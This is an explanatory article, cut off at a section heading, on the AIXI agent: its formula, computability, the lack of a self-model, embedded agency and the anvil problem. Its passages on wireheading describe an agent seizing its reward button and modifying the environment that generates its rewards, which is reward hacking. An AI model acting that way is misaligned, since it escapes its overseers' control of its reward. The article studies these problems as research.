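# Known problems of AIXI: the missing self-model, reward hacking and the serial agent

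## What AIXI is, and the list of objections to it

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. For every possible past, it specifies the action an agent should take to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime, without knowing beforehand what kind of world it is in. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 by combining two older theories. The first is Ray Solomonoff's method from the 1960s for predicting a sequence of symbols, which considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence and gives more credence to shorter programs. The second is decision theory, which provides a rule for choosing among actions whose results are uncertain. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the mixture of programs.

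No computer can run AIXI. Researchers study it because its definition is complete, so critics can check their objections against a formula. Critics have raised several objections, and most involve problems that a faster computer would not fix.

### The interaction cycle

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from a numerical score. In each cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, a number. The observation and reward make up the percept $e_k$. The actions and percepts so far form the history, and the agent can use all of it to choose its next action. Rewards can be sparse. For example, a chess-playing agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in every other cycle.

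*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on a tape that the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on a tape that the agent reads. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations. These work tapes are "mutually inaccessible", so the environment cannot read or alter the agent's calculations. Many of the objections to AIXI stem from this arrangement.

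### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole agent on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter $q$ stands for a program, and $U$ is AIXI's reference machine, a universal Turing machine, meaning one that can run any program. The last sum is over every program that prints exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ when $U$ runs it with the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ as input. The percepts before cycle $k$ have already happened, so a program that gets any of them wrong contributes nothing. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way.

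Each remaining program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is the universal prior, and AIXI's hypothesis class is the set of environments with non-zero weight under it. The class contains every environment that a program can compute. It also contains noisy environments, because a noisy environment amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones.

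The square bracket holds the rewards from the present cycle to the horizon $m$, the last cycle of the agent's life. To the left of the bracket, maximisation over actions alternates with summation over percepts, in the order they occur. The agent must choose $a_k$ before $e_k$ arrives, but it can respond to $e_k$ when it chooses $a_{k+1}$. A chess program searches ahead in a similar way, but it assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply, while AIXI averages over all the replies that its remaining programs allow.

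The formula does not divide the weights of the remaining programs by their total to turn them into probabilities. The division is unnecessary because it would scale every action's score by the same factor and leave their ranking unchanged.

### A two-lever example

Suppose that the sum contains only two programs (the real sum has infinitely many) and that the agent's lifetime is two cycles. The agent chooses between two levers, and its percept is only the reward.

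| Program | Length | Weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 4 |

The weights stand in the ratio four to one, so A has a share of 0.8 and B a share of 0.2.

If the agent pulls Left first, it gets a reward of 1 whichever program is correct, so it learns nothing. In the second cycle, Left is again worth 1 and Right is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the agent pulls Left again and ends with a total reward of 2.

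If the agent pulls Right first, a reward of 0 (probability 0.8) eliminates B, and the agent then pulls Left for a sure 1. A reward of 4 (probability 0.2) eliminates A, and the agent pulls Right again for another 4. The expected total is 0.8 × (0 + 1) + 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4. The formula's raw weights give the same comparison, with scores of 12/32 for Right and 10/32 for Left, so AIXI pulls Right.

With only one cycle remaining, AIXI would have pulled Left, since 1 is more than 0.8. It has no separate instruction to explore; it accepts a lower expected reward now because what it learns raises its expected reward in the next cycle by more. The alternation of maximum and sum makes this possible by letting the second pull depend on the result of the first. An agent that had to choose both pulls in advance could do no better than Left twice, for a total of 2, because Right followed by Left yields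 1.8 on average and Right twice yields 1.6.

If the reference machine's language instead takes 6 bits to express B, the shares become 8/9 and 1/9. Pulling Right first is then worth 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 8, or about 1.78, which is less than the 2 from pulling Left twice. So the agent pulls Left both times and never finds out whether the right lever pays 4. With a third cycle, it would explore, because exploring would be worth about 3.11 and staying with Left only 3. The agent's behaviour can depend on a one-bit difference between languages and on how long it has to profit from what it learns.

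### Actions as free input, and sequences that stop

In the expression $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$, the program $q$ receives the actions as input. Neither A nor B predicts which lever the agent will pull, and neither would need to be longer if the agent had peculiar habits. The sum includes the programs that produce the right percepts, given the actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mark this with a double bar, writing $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ for the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The machine reads actions only up to time $t$ before it produces $e_t$, so future actions cannot influence present percepts.

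An environment in this sense takes AIXI's actions as input. A program that simulated a whole universe from its first moment, including a robot and the computer in its head, would need no input, because the robot's movements would follow from the physics. Such a program could affect AIXI's choice only if someone added a place where actions enter from outside and override what the physics would have made the robot do.

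The programs in the mixture have another peculiarity: some of them print a few percepts and then compute forever without printing another. No general method can pick these programs out in advance, so the theory has to allow for sequences that simply stop. An ordinary probability measure splits the probability of a sequence completely among its continuations. A semimeasure may lose some on the way. In the definition that Wyeth and Hutter use, it is a function $\nu$ on finite strings with

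$$\nu(x)\;\geq\;\sum_{a}\nu(xa),$$

where $a$ runs over the symbols that can come next. Suppose $\nu$ gives the string "1" a value of 1, "10" a value of 1/2 and "11" a value of 1/4. The remaining quarter lies on the possibility that nothing follows the first symbol. For environments the condition applies to percepts under given actions: whatever the agent does next, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than the probability of the history so far. Work on whether AIXI can foresee its own death makes use of this missing weight.

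Wyeth and Hutter also give a second way to build AIXI's mixture, which is to take a weighted sum of all the lower semicomputable environments of this kind, with a positive weight on each. An environment is lower semicomputable if a computer can approximate its probabilities from below, ever more closely, without necessarily knowing how close it has come. The result agrees with the sum over programs up to a constant factor, so later work uses whichever form is more convenient.

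### A definition of optimal behaviour

Hutter wanted such a formula because he thought general intelligence needed a definition before it needed more hardware. With unlimited computing power, he observed in 2003, optimal chess would be trivial, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not, because nobody has defined those problems well enough for a machine to start on them. He offered AIXI as the definition, and repeated in 2012 that it is "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". The reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on AI safety, similarly describes AIXI as a valuable illustration of what such an agent could do and what it arguably could not, rather than a design for a real system.

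The 2003 paper nevertheless says there are "strong arguments" that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", so critics can fairly judge the theory by that claim.

Hutter constructed a version, AIXItl, that a computer could run in principle. Its candidate agents are programs of at most $l$ bits that compute for at most $t$ steps in each cycle. Each candidate outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. AIXItl searches for proofs that a candidate never overestimates its reward, discards the candidates for which it finds none, and in each cycle carries out the action of the remaining candidate with the highest estimate. Hutter argues that AIXItl outperforms every other agent under the same two limits. Its computing time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, which is about $10^{30}$ times $t$ for candidates of just 100 bits.

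Rougher approximations of AIXI do run. The best known, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the set of all programs with a technique from data compression, and the exhaustive search through futures with random sampling. Hutter reports that by 2012 it had learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a small version of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. It keeps AIXI's cycle of actions and percepts and its single reward number.

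### Dualistic and embedded agents

A dualistic agent interacts with its environment only through actions and percepts. Many writers call such an agent "Cartesian", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI this way and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating the player. AIXI's actions adapt to what it perceives, but the environment cannot change its policy, the rule that turns histories into actions.

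An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast a dualistic agent, Alexei, with an embedded one, Emmy. They consider AIXI a good theoretical model of agents like Alexei. Emmy has concerns that Alexei does not. For example, while solving a problem she may unintentionally create a subsystem that pursues its own goals, and then she is threatened from inside as well as from outside.

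Rob Bensinger's essay *The Problem with AIXI* argues that the real fault is AIXI's tape arrangement, and that its incomputability is irrelevant. A computer running AIXItl would be a physical object. Its surroundings would affect it in ways it could not perceive, and it would affect them and itself in ways it did not choose. For example, heat from its processor might warp its own circuit board, even though no entry on the action tape corresponds to that heat. The objection is strong because it applies to any computable descendant of AIXI that keeps the tape arrangement, however good the approximation.

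### Tyler's four problems

Tim Tyler, who writes on evolution and machine intelligence, published a short list of the standing objections to AIXI as a video and an essay, both titled "On AIXI". Contributors to the forum LessWrong debated the list point by point. AIXI also came up on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, where one member, Matt Mahoney, objected that it is incomputable and that good approximations are hopeless beyond toy problems. The member who had brought it up, signing as Jan, conceded the point but replied that AIXI was meant as an inspiration, not a solution, and added notes on several videos. The notes on Tyler's video list four problems and give a verdict on most of them. The wording below follows those notes, not Tyler's script.

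The first problem is that AIXI has no representation of itself and is not embedded in its environment. The notes call this "not a serious flaw". It combines at least two complaints. One is that AIXI has no model of its own algorithm. The agent is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class, so none of its hypotheses can contain an exact copy of it. The other is that AIXI has no model of its body as an object that can break. An agent might have either kind of knowledge without the other. Jan adds a separate complaint from the comments under the video, that AIXI has no access to its own reasoning and so could not explain it. In 2012, Hutter wrote that self-awareness in a technical sense might require no more than having and using a model of oneself, including aspects of one's own algorithm, and he left it as a question whether AIXI has this.

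The second is wireheading. AIXI maximises the sum of its rewards, and the formula has no term for what those rewards were supposed to measure. If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button, a robot that gets hold of the button can have the highest reward in every cycle without doing any of the work. According to the notes, this would endanger the agent's long-term survival. Wireheading is the only one of the four objections that the notes do not describe as "not serious".

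Third, the world is parallel, while AIXI is a serial agent that a Turing machine models one step at a time. The notes state that a serial machine can simulate parallel processes, which answers part of the objection. But the reward also arrives serially, one number per cycle, and according to the notes this makes it unsuitable for a world in which many things happen at once. The notes still describe the problem as not serious.

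The fourth objection is that AIXI measures simplicity by program length, which depends on the language the program is written in, and nobody knows whether any language is the right one. The notes rate this as not serious either. The lever example gives some reason to doubt that rating, because one extra bit on program B turned an agent that would have discovered the better lever into one that never tried it.

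### Which objections became theorems

Several of the verdicts have not held up. On the fourth problem, Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. Such a theorem would have guaranteed that the choice of reference machine makes only a limited difference. Without it, a badly chosen machine can mislead the agent permanently, which weakened the claims for AIXI's optimality.

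The formal work on wireheading came earlier and pointed against Hutter's expectation. Hutter thought in 2012 that AIXI would probably not "take drugs", because an agent that did so would soon die and forgo its later rewards. He did, however, refer readers to a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that treats the question formally. The discussion thread *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* describes two further results. Daniel Dewey showed in 2011 that agents like AIXI will in general find and modify the parts of the environment that generate their rewards. In 2012 Bill Hibbard set out conditions under which an agent would leave those parts alone, including that it has a utility function instead of a reward signal.

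The missing self-model took longest to reach this stage, although researchers had by then built several embedded variants of AIXI to get around it. The most direct repair is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter remark that people had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. They proved that the resulting mixture can fail to learn a trivially simple environment if an adversary picks the actions, but left open whether it fails when the agent picks them itself. None of these theorems deals with the serial machine or the single stream of reward.

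## Why AIXI has no model of itself

The first complaint on Tyler's list, that AIXI has no representation of itself, combines three claims. The first is that AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as input, so none of them represents an action as having physical causes. The second is that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class, so no hypothesis can contain AIXI exactly. The third is that AIXI's formula doesn't represent the agent's reasoning as a physical process, whereas a real machine needs time and electricity to reach a decision and gives off heat.

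One of these claims can be true without the other. A chess program is easy to compute, yet its search tree contains only moves and positions, not the laptop it runs on. People, by contrast, can't simulate their own brains neuron by neuron, but most know that they think more slowly when they are tired.

### Actions without causes

An AIXI hypothesis takes actions only as input, so it is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out. For example, AIXI's hypotheses assign no probability to AIXI pulling the left lever next.

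AIXI can still learn that its body is unreliable. If a motor jams, programs that predict no movement after the command "raise arm" gain a larger share of the total weight. But AIXI always assumes the command itself is the one its maximisation returned, because, as Wyeth and Hutter put it, AIXI treats its policy as fixed. It can therefore represent a blow to the head that scrambles its commands on the way to the arm, but not one that makes it choose worse commands.

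Leaving the actions out also spares AIXI a problem that agents with self-knowledge face. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. Suppose the agent knows that it will take the five. The probability of action $A$, taking the ten, is then zero, and the probability of any outcome $B$ given that action has no value:

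$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(B\wedge A)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it looks for a proof of the statement "taking the five yields $5 and taking the ten yields $0", and takes the five if it finds one. If it found a proof, it would take the five, and the statement would be true, because in logic a false condition ("the agent takes the ten") implies anything. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. So, given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

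AIXI cannot make this mistake because each of its programs has to produce percepts for either choice, and none of them specifies which choice AIXI will make. A version of AIXI that models its own actions would need another way to compare them meaningfully.

### How hard AIXI is to compute

No computer can run AIXI, but some incomputable functions are closer to computable than others. Leike and Hutter measured how far away AIXI is. The important threshold in their analysis is limit computability. A function $f$ is limit computable if some program $\phi$ takes an input $x$ and a number of steps $k$, always returns an answer, and satisfies

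$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\phi(x,k)=f(x).$$

Such a program is an anytime algorithm, which means a user can stop it at any moment and take its current answer. The answer will be close to correct if the program has run for long enough, but the user does not know how long that is. A simple example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. No program can decide this in every case, but one can start with the answer "no", run the given program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. This procedure changes its answer at most once and settles on the right one.

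Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything harder, and an ideal that cannot be approximated cannot guide practical research. By default, AIXI is not limit computable, for two reasons.

One problem is ties. Suppose a computer estimates the values of two levers as 0.79 and 0.81, then as 0.799 and 0.801, and so on. The values may be equal or differ very slightly, and no finite amount of computing is guaranteed to settle which. If the levers are equally good, the agent can pull either, but the exact policy depends on whether there is a tie. Accepting an ε-optimal policy, whose expected reward is always within some small amount ε of the best possible, avoids this problem.

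The other reason arises when the agent's lifetime is unlimited. Hutter's original definition of value for that case counts reward only from histories that continue forever, and a computer cannot confirm from a finite part of a history that the history will continue forever. Leike and Hutter replace this with a recursive definition that counts each reward as it arrives.

The table gives upper bounds on how hard each version is to compute. $\Delta^0_1$ means computable and $\Delta^0_2$ means limit computable. Each further level requires a machine with an oracle for the halting problem for machines at the level below.

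| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition, unlimited lifetime | $\Delta^0_4$ | $\Delta^0_3$ |
| Original definition, fixed lifetime | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
| Recursive definition, unlimited lifetime | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |

A limit-computable, ε-optimal AIXI exists, even with an unlimited lifetime. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI with the original definition and an unlimited lifetime is not limit computable, even within ε, but only for specially constructed reference machines. Their proof that exact AIXI is not computable covers every reference machine.

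Learning causes much of the difficulty. If the agent knows its environment, and the environment is certain never to stop, a computer can find an ε-optimal policy, given a computable discount on later rewards. A similar difficulty remains when agents seek information instead of reward. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), places two such agents at $\Delta^0_3$ for finite horizons, with limit-computable ε-optimal versions.

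### The proof that no hypothesis contains AIXI

The proof in *On the Computability of AIXI* is a diagonal argument, which builds an environment designed to make one particular agent do badly. Suppose that a program could compute AIXI's policy, $\pi^*$. Then someone could write an environment $\mu$ that runs $\pi^*$ alongside the agent and checks whether they choose the same actions. The reward is 0 as long as the agent follows $\pi^*$, and 1 in every cycle from the first deviation onward.

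Since $\mu$ is computable, it belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class and has some positive prior weight $w_\mu$. When AIXI acts in $\mu$, it follows its own policy, so it receives a reward of 0 in every cycle. It also learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, so its expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, approaches 0 and eventually drops below $w_\mu$.

But $\mu$ has predicted every percept correctly, so its share of the total weight is still at least $w_\mu$, and according to $\mu$ a deviation would earn the maximum of 1 from then on. Deviating is therefore worth at least $w_\mu$. Let $h$ be the history so far, $\pi$ a policy that deviates now, and $V$ the expected reward under AIXI's mixture $\xi$. AIXI's policy is the best available under that mixture, so

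$$w_\mu \;>\; V^*_\xi(h)\;\geq\; V^{\pi}_\xi(h)\;\geq\; w_\mu,$$

which is impossible. If $w_\mu$ were one thousandth, for instance, AIXI would expect less than a thousandth from obeying and at least a thousandth from deviating, and would still obey. So no program computes $\pi^*$.

The argument must also cover environments whose probabilities a computer can only approximate from below, because AIXI's hypothesis class includes them. Suppose one of these environments displayed, for every history, the action AIXI would choose. A computer could run the approximation until the probability of one action passed one half, and that action would be AIXI's choice. This would make AIXI computable, which it is not, so the class contains no such environment.

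However, this result applies only to AIXI's complete rule, which gives its response to every possible history. Its behaviour in one particular world may be very simple. In the version of the lever example where AIXI pulls Left every time, a one-line program predicts its behaviour perfectly. AIXI's hypotheses can therefore include good models of what it does, and even of a machine that approximates it, but none can include the complete rule.

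AIXI predicts nearly as well as the best computable predictor, even if the true environment is uncomputable and so outside its hypothesis class. Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. For a hypothesis of weight 1/1024, the limit is 10 bits over the agent's life. But the known optimality results for AIXI's actions assume that the true environment is in the class or is drawn from AIXI's own prior. A world that contains AIXI itself, or another AIXI, breaks that assumption.

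AIXItl, which limits the length and computing time of its candidate programs, has the same problem. It needs far more computing time than it allows those programs, so it cannot run itself as one of them. Including the agent among its own hypotheses requires a different hypothesis class, such as the one researchers have built with reflective oracles.

### The dispute over injection code

In the LessWrong debate on Tyler's list, a critic and a defender of AIXI argued about whether evidence could make up for the missing self-model. The defender thought the claim that AIXI could not understand its own body was plainly wrong.

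The critic asked what AIXI would conclude if it arose in a simple universe, one that a short program $P$ computes. Since $P$ alone has no place for AIXI's actions to enter, the simplest hypothesis is presumably $P$ with two additions. One piece of code injects AIXI's actions at its physical output ports, overriding whatever the physics would have produced there. The other reads off what arrives at its input ports and returns it as percepts. AIXI would then expect the injection to work for as long as the ports survived, even if it had destroyed the computer behind them. (This is the root of the anvil problem, the worry that AIXI would casually wreck its own hardware.)

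The defender replied that evidence would correct this. For an AIXI that had studied similar machines, physics or its own inner workings, the simplest hypothesis would be that its outputs came from the same physics as everything else. Adding exceptions to the laws of physics makes a hypothesis more complex, and AIXI gives complex hypotheses less weight.

The critic then distinguished a computable universe from a computable environment. AIXI considers only environments, so a candidate program needs the extra code to be considered at all. The defender granted that the program has to handle the input somehow, but saw no need to inject actions that the program could work out from the hardware. Even partial success at this would help, because AIXI could use information about the hardware to encode its own outputs more briefly.

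The defender also suggested treating the debate as a programming problem and running experiments in Python. In the strongest reply of the exchange, the critic argued that AIXI's actions make no difference in an environment without injection code. Every action has the same expected reward there, so the environment doesn't affect which action AIXI chooses.

Suppose AIXI puts 99 percent of its weight on a physics-only hypothesis, under which the agent receives a reward of 0.5 whatever it does, and 1 percent on a hypothesis with injection code, under which Left gives 1 and Right gives 0. Left scores 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505 and Right scores 0.495. AIXI therefore pulls Left, just as it would if the injection hypothesis had all the weight. The defender may well be right about which hypothesis the evidence favours, but that does not change which action AIXI takes.

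### Christiano's despair argument

If the hypothesis with nearly all the weight has no influence on the agent's actions, those actions depend on the other hypotheses. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano asks which ones. He imagines a physical computer that runs an approximation of AIXI inside an indestructible box, with one wire for incoming signals and another for the agent's outputs. The universe has simple laws that the agent can infer. Given those laws, defining the signals on the two wires takes another 10,000 bits.

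Christiano compares two models that the agent might learn. In the spliced model, the agent's outputs set the values on the output wire, and everything else, including the computer in the box, follows physical law. In the physics-only model, the outputs have no effect, and physical law alone puts the right values on the wire because the computer is a physical object. Both models predict the agent's percepts perfectly, but the physics-only model is about 10,000 bits shorter, so it gets about $2^{10{,}000}$ times the weight.

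The physics-only model then drops out, as the critic observed. Christiano thinks the spliced model is unlikely to take over and make the agent behave sensibly, because a great many strange models are longer than pure physics and shorter than the splice. In one deliberately silly example, the outputs have no effect unless the agent sends a particular string of 19 digits, which brings a large reward. If that clause adds 100 bits, the strange model still outweighs the splice by a factor of $2^{9{,}900}$. The agent would send the string, get nothing, and go on to the next string. Christiano expects the real behaviour to differ in detail but be just as arbitrary.

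The argument cannot apply to AIXI exactly as Hutter defined it. A universe containing AIXI would be incomputable, so the physics-only model would not be in AIXI's hypothesis class. Christiano begins by pretending that a physical computer performs perfect induction and then turns to the approximate case.

In that case, the agent may be able to avoid the problem. It is part of the universe it is modelling and cannot simulate all of it, so it can check the physics-only model against only a few of the bits on the output wire. It can check the spliced model against nearly all of them by comparing the wire with its own record. If each unchecked bit counts against a model, the spliced model may score better.

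Christiano does not trust this escape. A competent reasoner should assign some fixed probability to a model being exactly right, even if it can verify only part of the model. The agent might also observe its own hardware. If it sees even one physical cause of the value on the wire, the spliced model loses most of its advantage, because that model is then right only if the physics is right too. The agent's inference software might also use the fact that an algorithm produces its outputs. In each case the agent does worse because it understands more, which is undesirable in a design.

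Cole Wyeth, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on embeddedness failures, gives two replies in a comment under *AIXI and Existential Despair*. The first is that AIXI's complexity penalty does not apply to actions. In Hutter's definition, each hypothesis receives the actions as input, so it needs no code to explain them. Wyeth therefore thinks the argument mainly concerns agents whose actions can be corrupted from outside, or variants that predict actions and percepts as one sequence, like the joint AIXI in his paper with Hutter.

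Wyeth's point is correct about the definition, but it does not clearly answer Christiano's bit count. The actions may take no bits to specify, but the instruction that connects them to one particular wire in the universe still takes some. Wyeth's point is stronger when a hypothesis would otherwise have to describe the agent's machinery at length. In Christiano's example the machinery adds no bits, because the short laws and initial conditions already produce it.

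Wyeth's second reply is that AIXI would disregard the possibility that the environment computes its actions, because this possibility cancels out of the comparison. Christiano agrees about the physics-only model but not about the strange models. Another commenter suggested that those cancel too, since for every model that predicts a reward for some string, another predicts an equal loss. Perfect cancellation seems unlikely, because the two programs would need to have exactly the same length. But nobody has proved that what remains would make the agent erratic, and whether it would may depend on the reference machine and on how the approximation works.

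### Thinking as a physical process

Rob Bensinger makes a more general objection, which he calls Solomonoff Cartesianism. In *The Problem with AIXI*, he lists three signs that AIXI is Cartesian: it acts as though it were immortal, its preferences concern only its own inputs, and it does not improve itself. All three come from the form of AIXI's hypotheses. Every hypothesis connects the agent's experience to the world by the same rule, that the agent perceives whatever the environment program prints. AIXI can compare many worlds under this rule, but it has no hypotheses about how its own computation fits into any of them. Bensinger wants an agent to have such "bridge hypotheses" and to revise them as evidence comes in.

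The missing self-model is clearest in AIXI's lack of self-improvement. Bensinger accepts that AIXItl with a camera could learn a good deal about its own hardware from its shadow, a mirror, the dent it leaves in a wall, or a filing cabinet full of AIXI specifications. It could work out that a computer is attached to the camera. But it would have no hypothesis under which a better processor in that computer led to better decisions. This is because AIXI's formula selects every future action by full maximisation. Plans with and without a hardware upgrade assume the same perfect decisions afterwards, so the upgrade seems to gain nothing.

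AIXI also cannot choose to think less. Its actions are the symbols it outputs, and choosing them takes no time within the model. A real machine may need to limit its thinking. For example, a robot on a low battery might do well to settle for a quick decision, and a machine in a hot room might need to compute less to avoid memory errors.

Memory is another part of the agent that AIXI's definition places outside the world. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) observes that theories like AIXI assume a perfect record of the agent's whole history, while a real agent's memory is part of the environment, which can alter it. In the paper's framework, an agent must behave truly randomly to act optimally in some environments. AIXI never needs to randomise, because it can always pick one of the actions with the highest expected reward. So including the agent's memory in the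 world can change which behaviour is best.

An AIXI specialist who replied anonymously to Bensinger was unconvinced. The specialist agreed that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but thought this was also true of people and probably of every agent, while admitting to having no formal version of that claim. The specialist added that an agent can learn how its observations and rewards depend on what it has seen and done, and that AIXI does this. Another LessWrong contributor similarly argued that Cartesian agents in general start without a model of themselves and have to build one from scratch, much as people tend to begin by believing in souls.

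The specialist is right that complete self-knowledge is too much to ask, but Bensinger's complaint would still apply if AIXI had detailed knowledge of its circuits. People understand very little about their neurons, yet they know that alcohol will impair their judgement, so they can decide in advance not to drive home. AIXI could learn that a damaged circuit distorts its commands, but it could not plan for a loss of judgement, because every plan it considers assumes that its judgement will be intact.

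### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to show how these gaps are related. Alexei, the dualistic agent, plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any button. He can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging, since nothing in the game can alter him.

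Emmy, the embedded agent, has no such function. Her choice is part of the world that contains her, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear in what sense she could have taken the others. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. Such a hypothesis would also have to include an exact model of Emmy, as big as Emmy herself. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can break or be rebuilt.

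In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of an embedded agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of parts similar to its surroundings. They warn against treating these properties as separate. For example, a world much larger than the agent might contain copies of it, making it unclear which outputs are the agent's own. They also say that AIXI models the environment as though it had a slot for the agent, much like the place in the critic's hypothesis where the injection code goes.

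They are concerned that AIXI gets its results from an agent much bigger than its world, and so leaves out the difficulties an agent faces when it is small and inside its world. They do not object to AIXI being impractical. They compare themselves to a theorist who defends an abstract model to a programmer by saying that it helps people understand something, whether or not anyone will run it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) draws the same contrast but uses "decoupled" instead of "dualistic". Its embedded agents form hypotheses about whole universes, each of which describes how the agent and its surroundings develop together, including how the agent learns. The agent is therefore uncertain about itself as well as the world, and it predicts its own actions along with its percepts. The paper's reason for the change is that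 other learning agents in the world form predictions about this agent, and it cannot model them accurately without modelling what they expect of it.

### What an approximate self-model would fix

Only the claim about computability rests on a theorem. No program computes AIXI's policy on any reference machine, so none of AIXI's hypotheses contains that policy. This is also the claim that an approximate self-model would best address. People have no exact model of themselves either, and AIXI's hypothesis class already includes programs that simulate rough versions of AIXI. AIXI would still lose its optimality guarantees in worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself.

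AIXI's actions are a free input by definition. The dispute is over the harm this does, and neither Christiano nor Wyeth has a theorem about that. A better self-model would not help, because the more completely a hypothesis explains the agent's behaviour by physics alone, the less the agent's actions matter under that hypothesis, and the less the hypothesis influences what the agent does.

The claim about thinking also rests on argument. An approximate self-model would partly answer this claim, because AIXI could learn how the state of its hardware affects its perceptions and the results of its commands. But it would still plan as though all its future choices were perfect. Changing that requires a different formula, in which the agent predicts its own future actions and can be wrong about them.

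## Whether AIXI would avoid its own destruction

The usual illustration of the missing self-model is a robot that runs an approximation of AIXI and drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. In Tim Tyler's version, the robot digs into its own brain with its mining claws. Both robots treat the computer that runs them as just another object within reach. Critics call this the anvil problem, and their argument has three steps:

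1. AIXI gives no weight to hypotheses in which its policy stops running.
2. AIXI therefore expects no special loss from dropping an anvil on its hardware.
3. A real machine that approximates AIXI might therefore do it.

### Hypotheses in which the agent stops

Whether the first premise is true depends on how the anvil stops the policy. If it breaks the robot's arm, AIXI can represent the damage just as it can represent a jammed motor. A commenter under *The Problem with AIXI* points out that AIXI's hypothesis class includes programs that ignore every action after a certain step and have a subroutine control the robot instead. Using such a program, AIXI could predict that damaging the subroutine would reduce its reward.

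The anvil might instead cut off the percepts. Cole Wyeth notes in another comment there that the class covers that case too, because it includes programs that stop printing. One AIXI specialist who read a draft of the essay put the prior probability of death at step $t$ at about $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $t$. Death at step 1,000,000 therefore starts out more likely than death at step 837,261, which presumably takes more bits to specify. The specialist thought the right experience could bring the probability of death arbitrarily close to 1, but wanted to see a proof or a disproof.

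The first premise is true only in a narrow sense: AIXI has no hypothesis in which the anvil damages its judgement.

Rob Bensinger argues that AIXI would neglect its own death even if its hypothesis class allowed for it. He says that for every program that reproduces the agent's past percepts and then stops, a shorter one reproduces them and carries on, because an instruction to stop takes extra bits. An agent that has never died has no evidence against the shorter program. Xia, an invented defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue, counters with the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, where a good predictor might well expect 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger accepts the example but doubts that a robot's experience before a fall follows such a pattern. In the robot's past, every run of zeros eventually ended in a one, and every punishment eventually stopped.

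The argument from length is not decisive. A program that simulates a physical world also needs code that reads the agent's percepts from some part of it, such as a camera. If an anvil crushes the camera, that code might search forever for its target, return blanks or pick up noise from the wreckage. Supplying an ordinary view of the laboratory would take further code. One commenter similarly argued that a program predicting normal experience after the impact is longer because it has to exempt one piece of the universe from physics. Another replied that every program AIXI considers already treats that piece as special, because the piece's behaviour has to match AIXI's percepts and actions. Which of these predictions takes the fewest bits may well depend on the reference machine.

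### Losing reward without a concept of death

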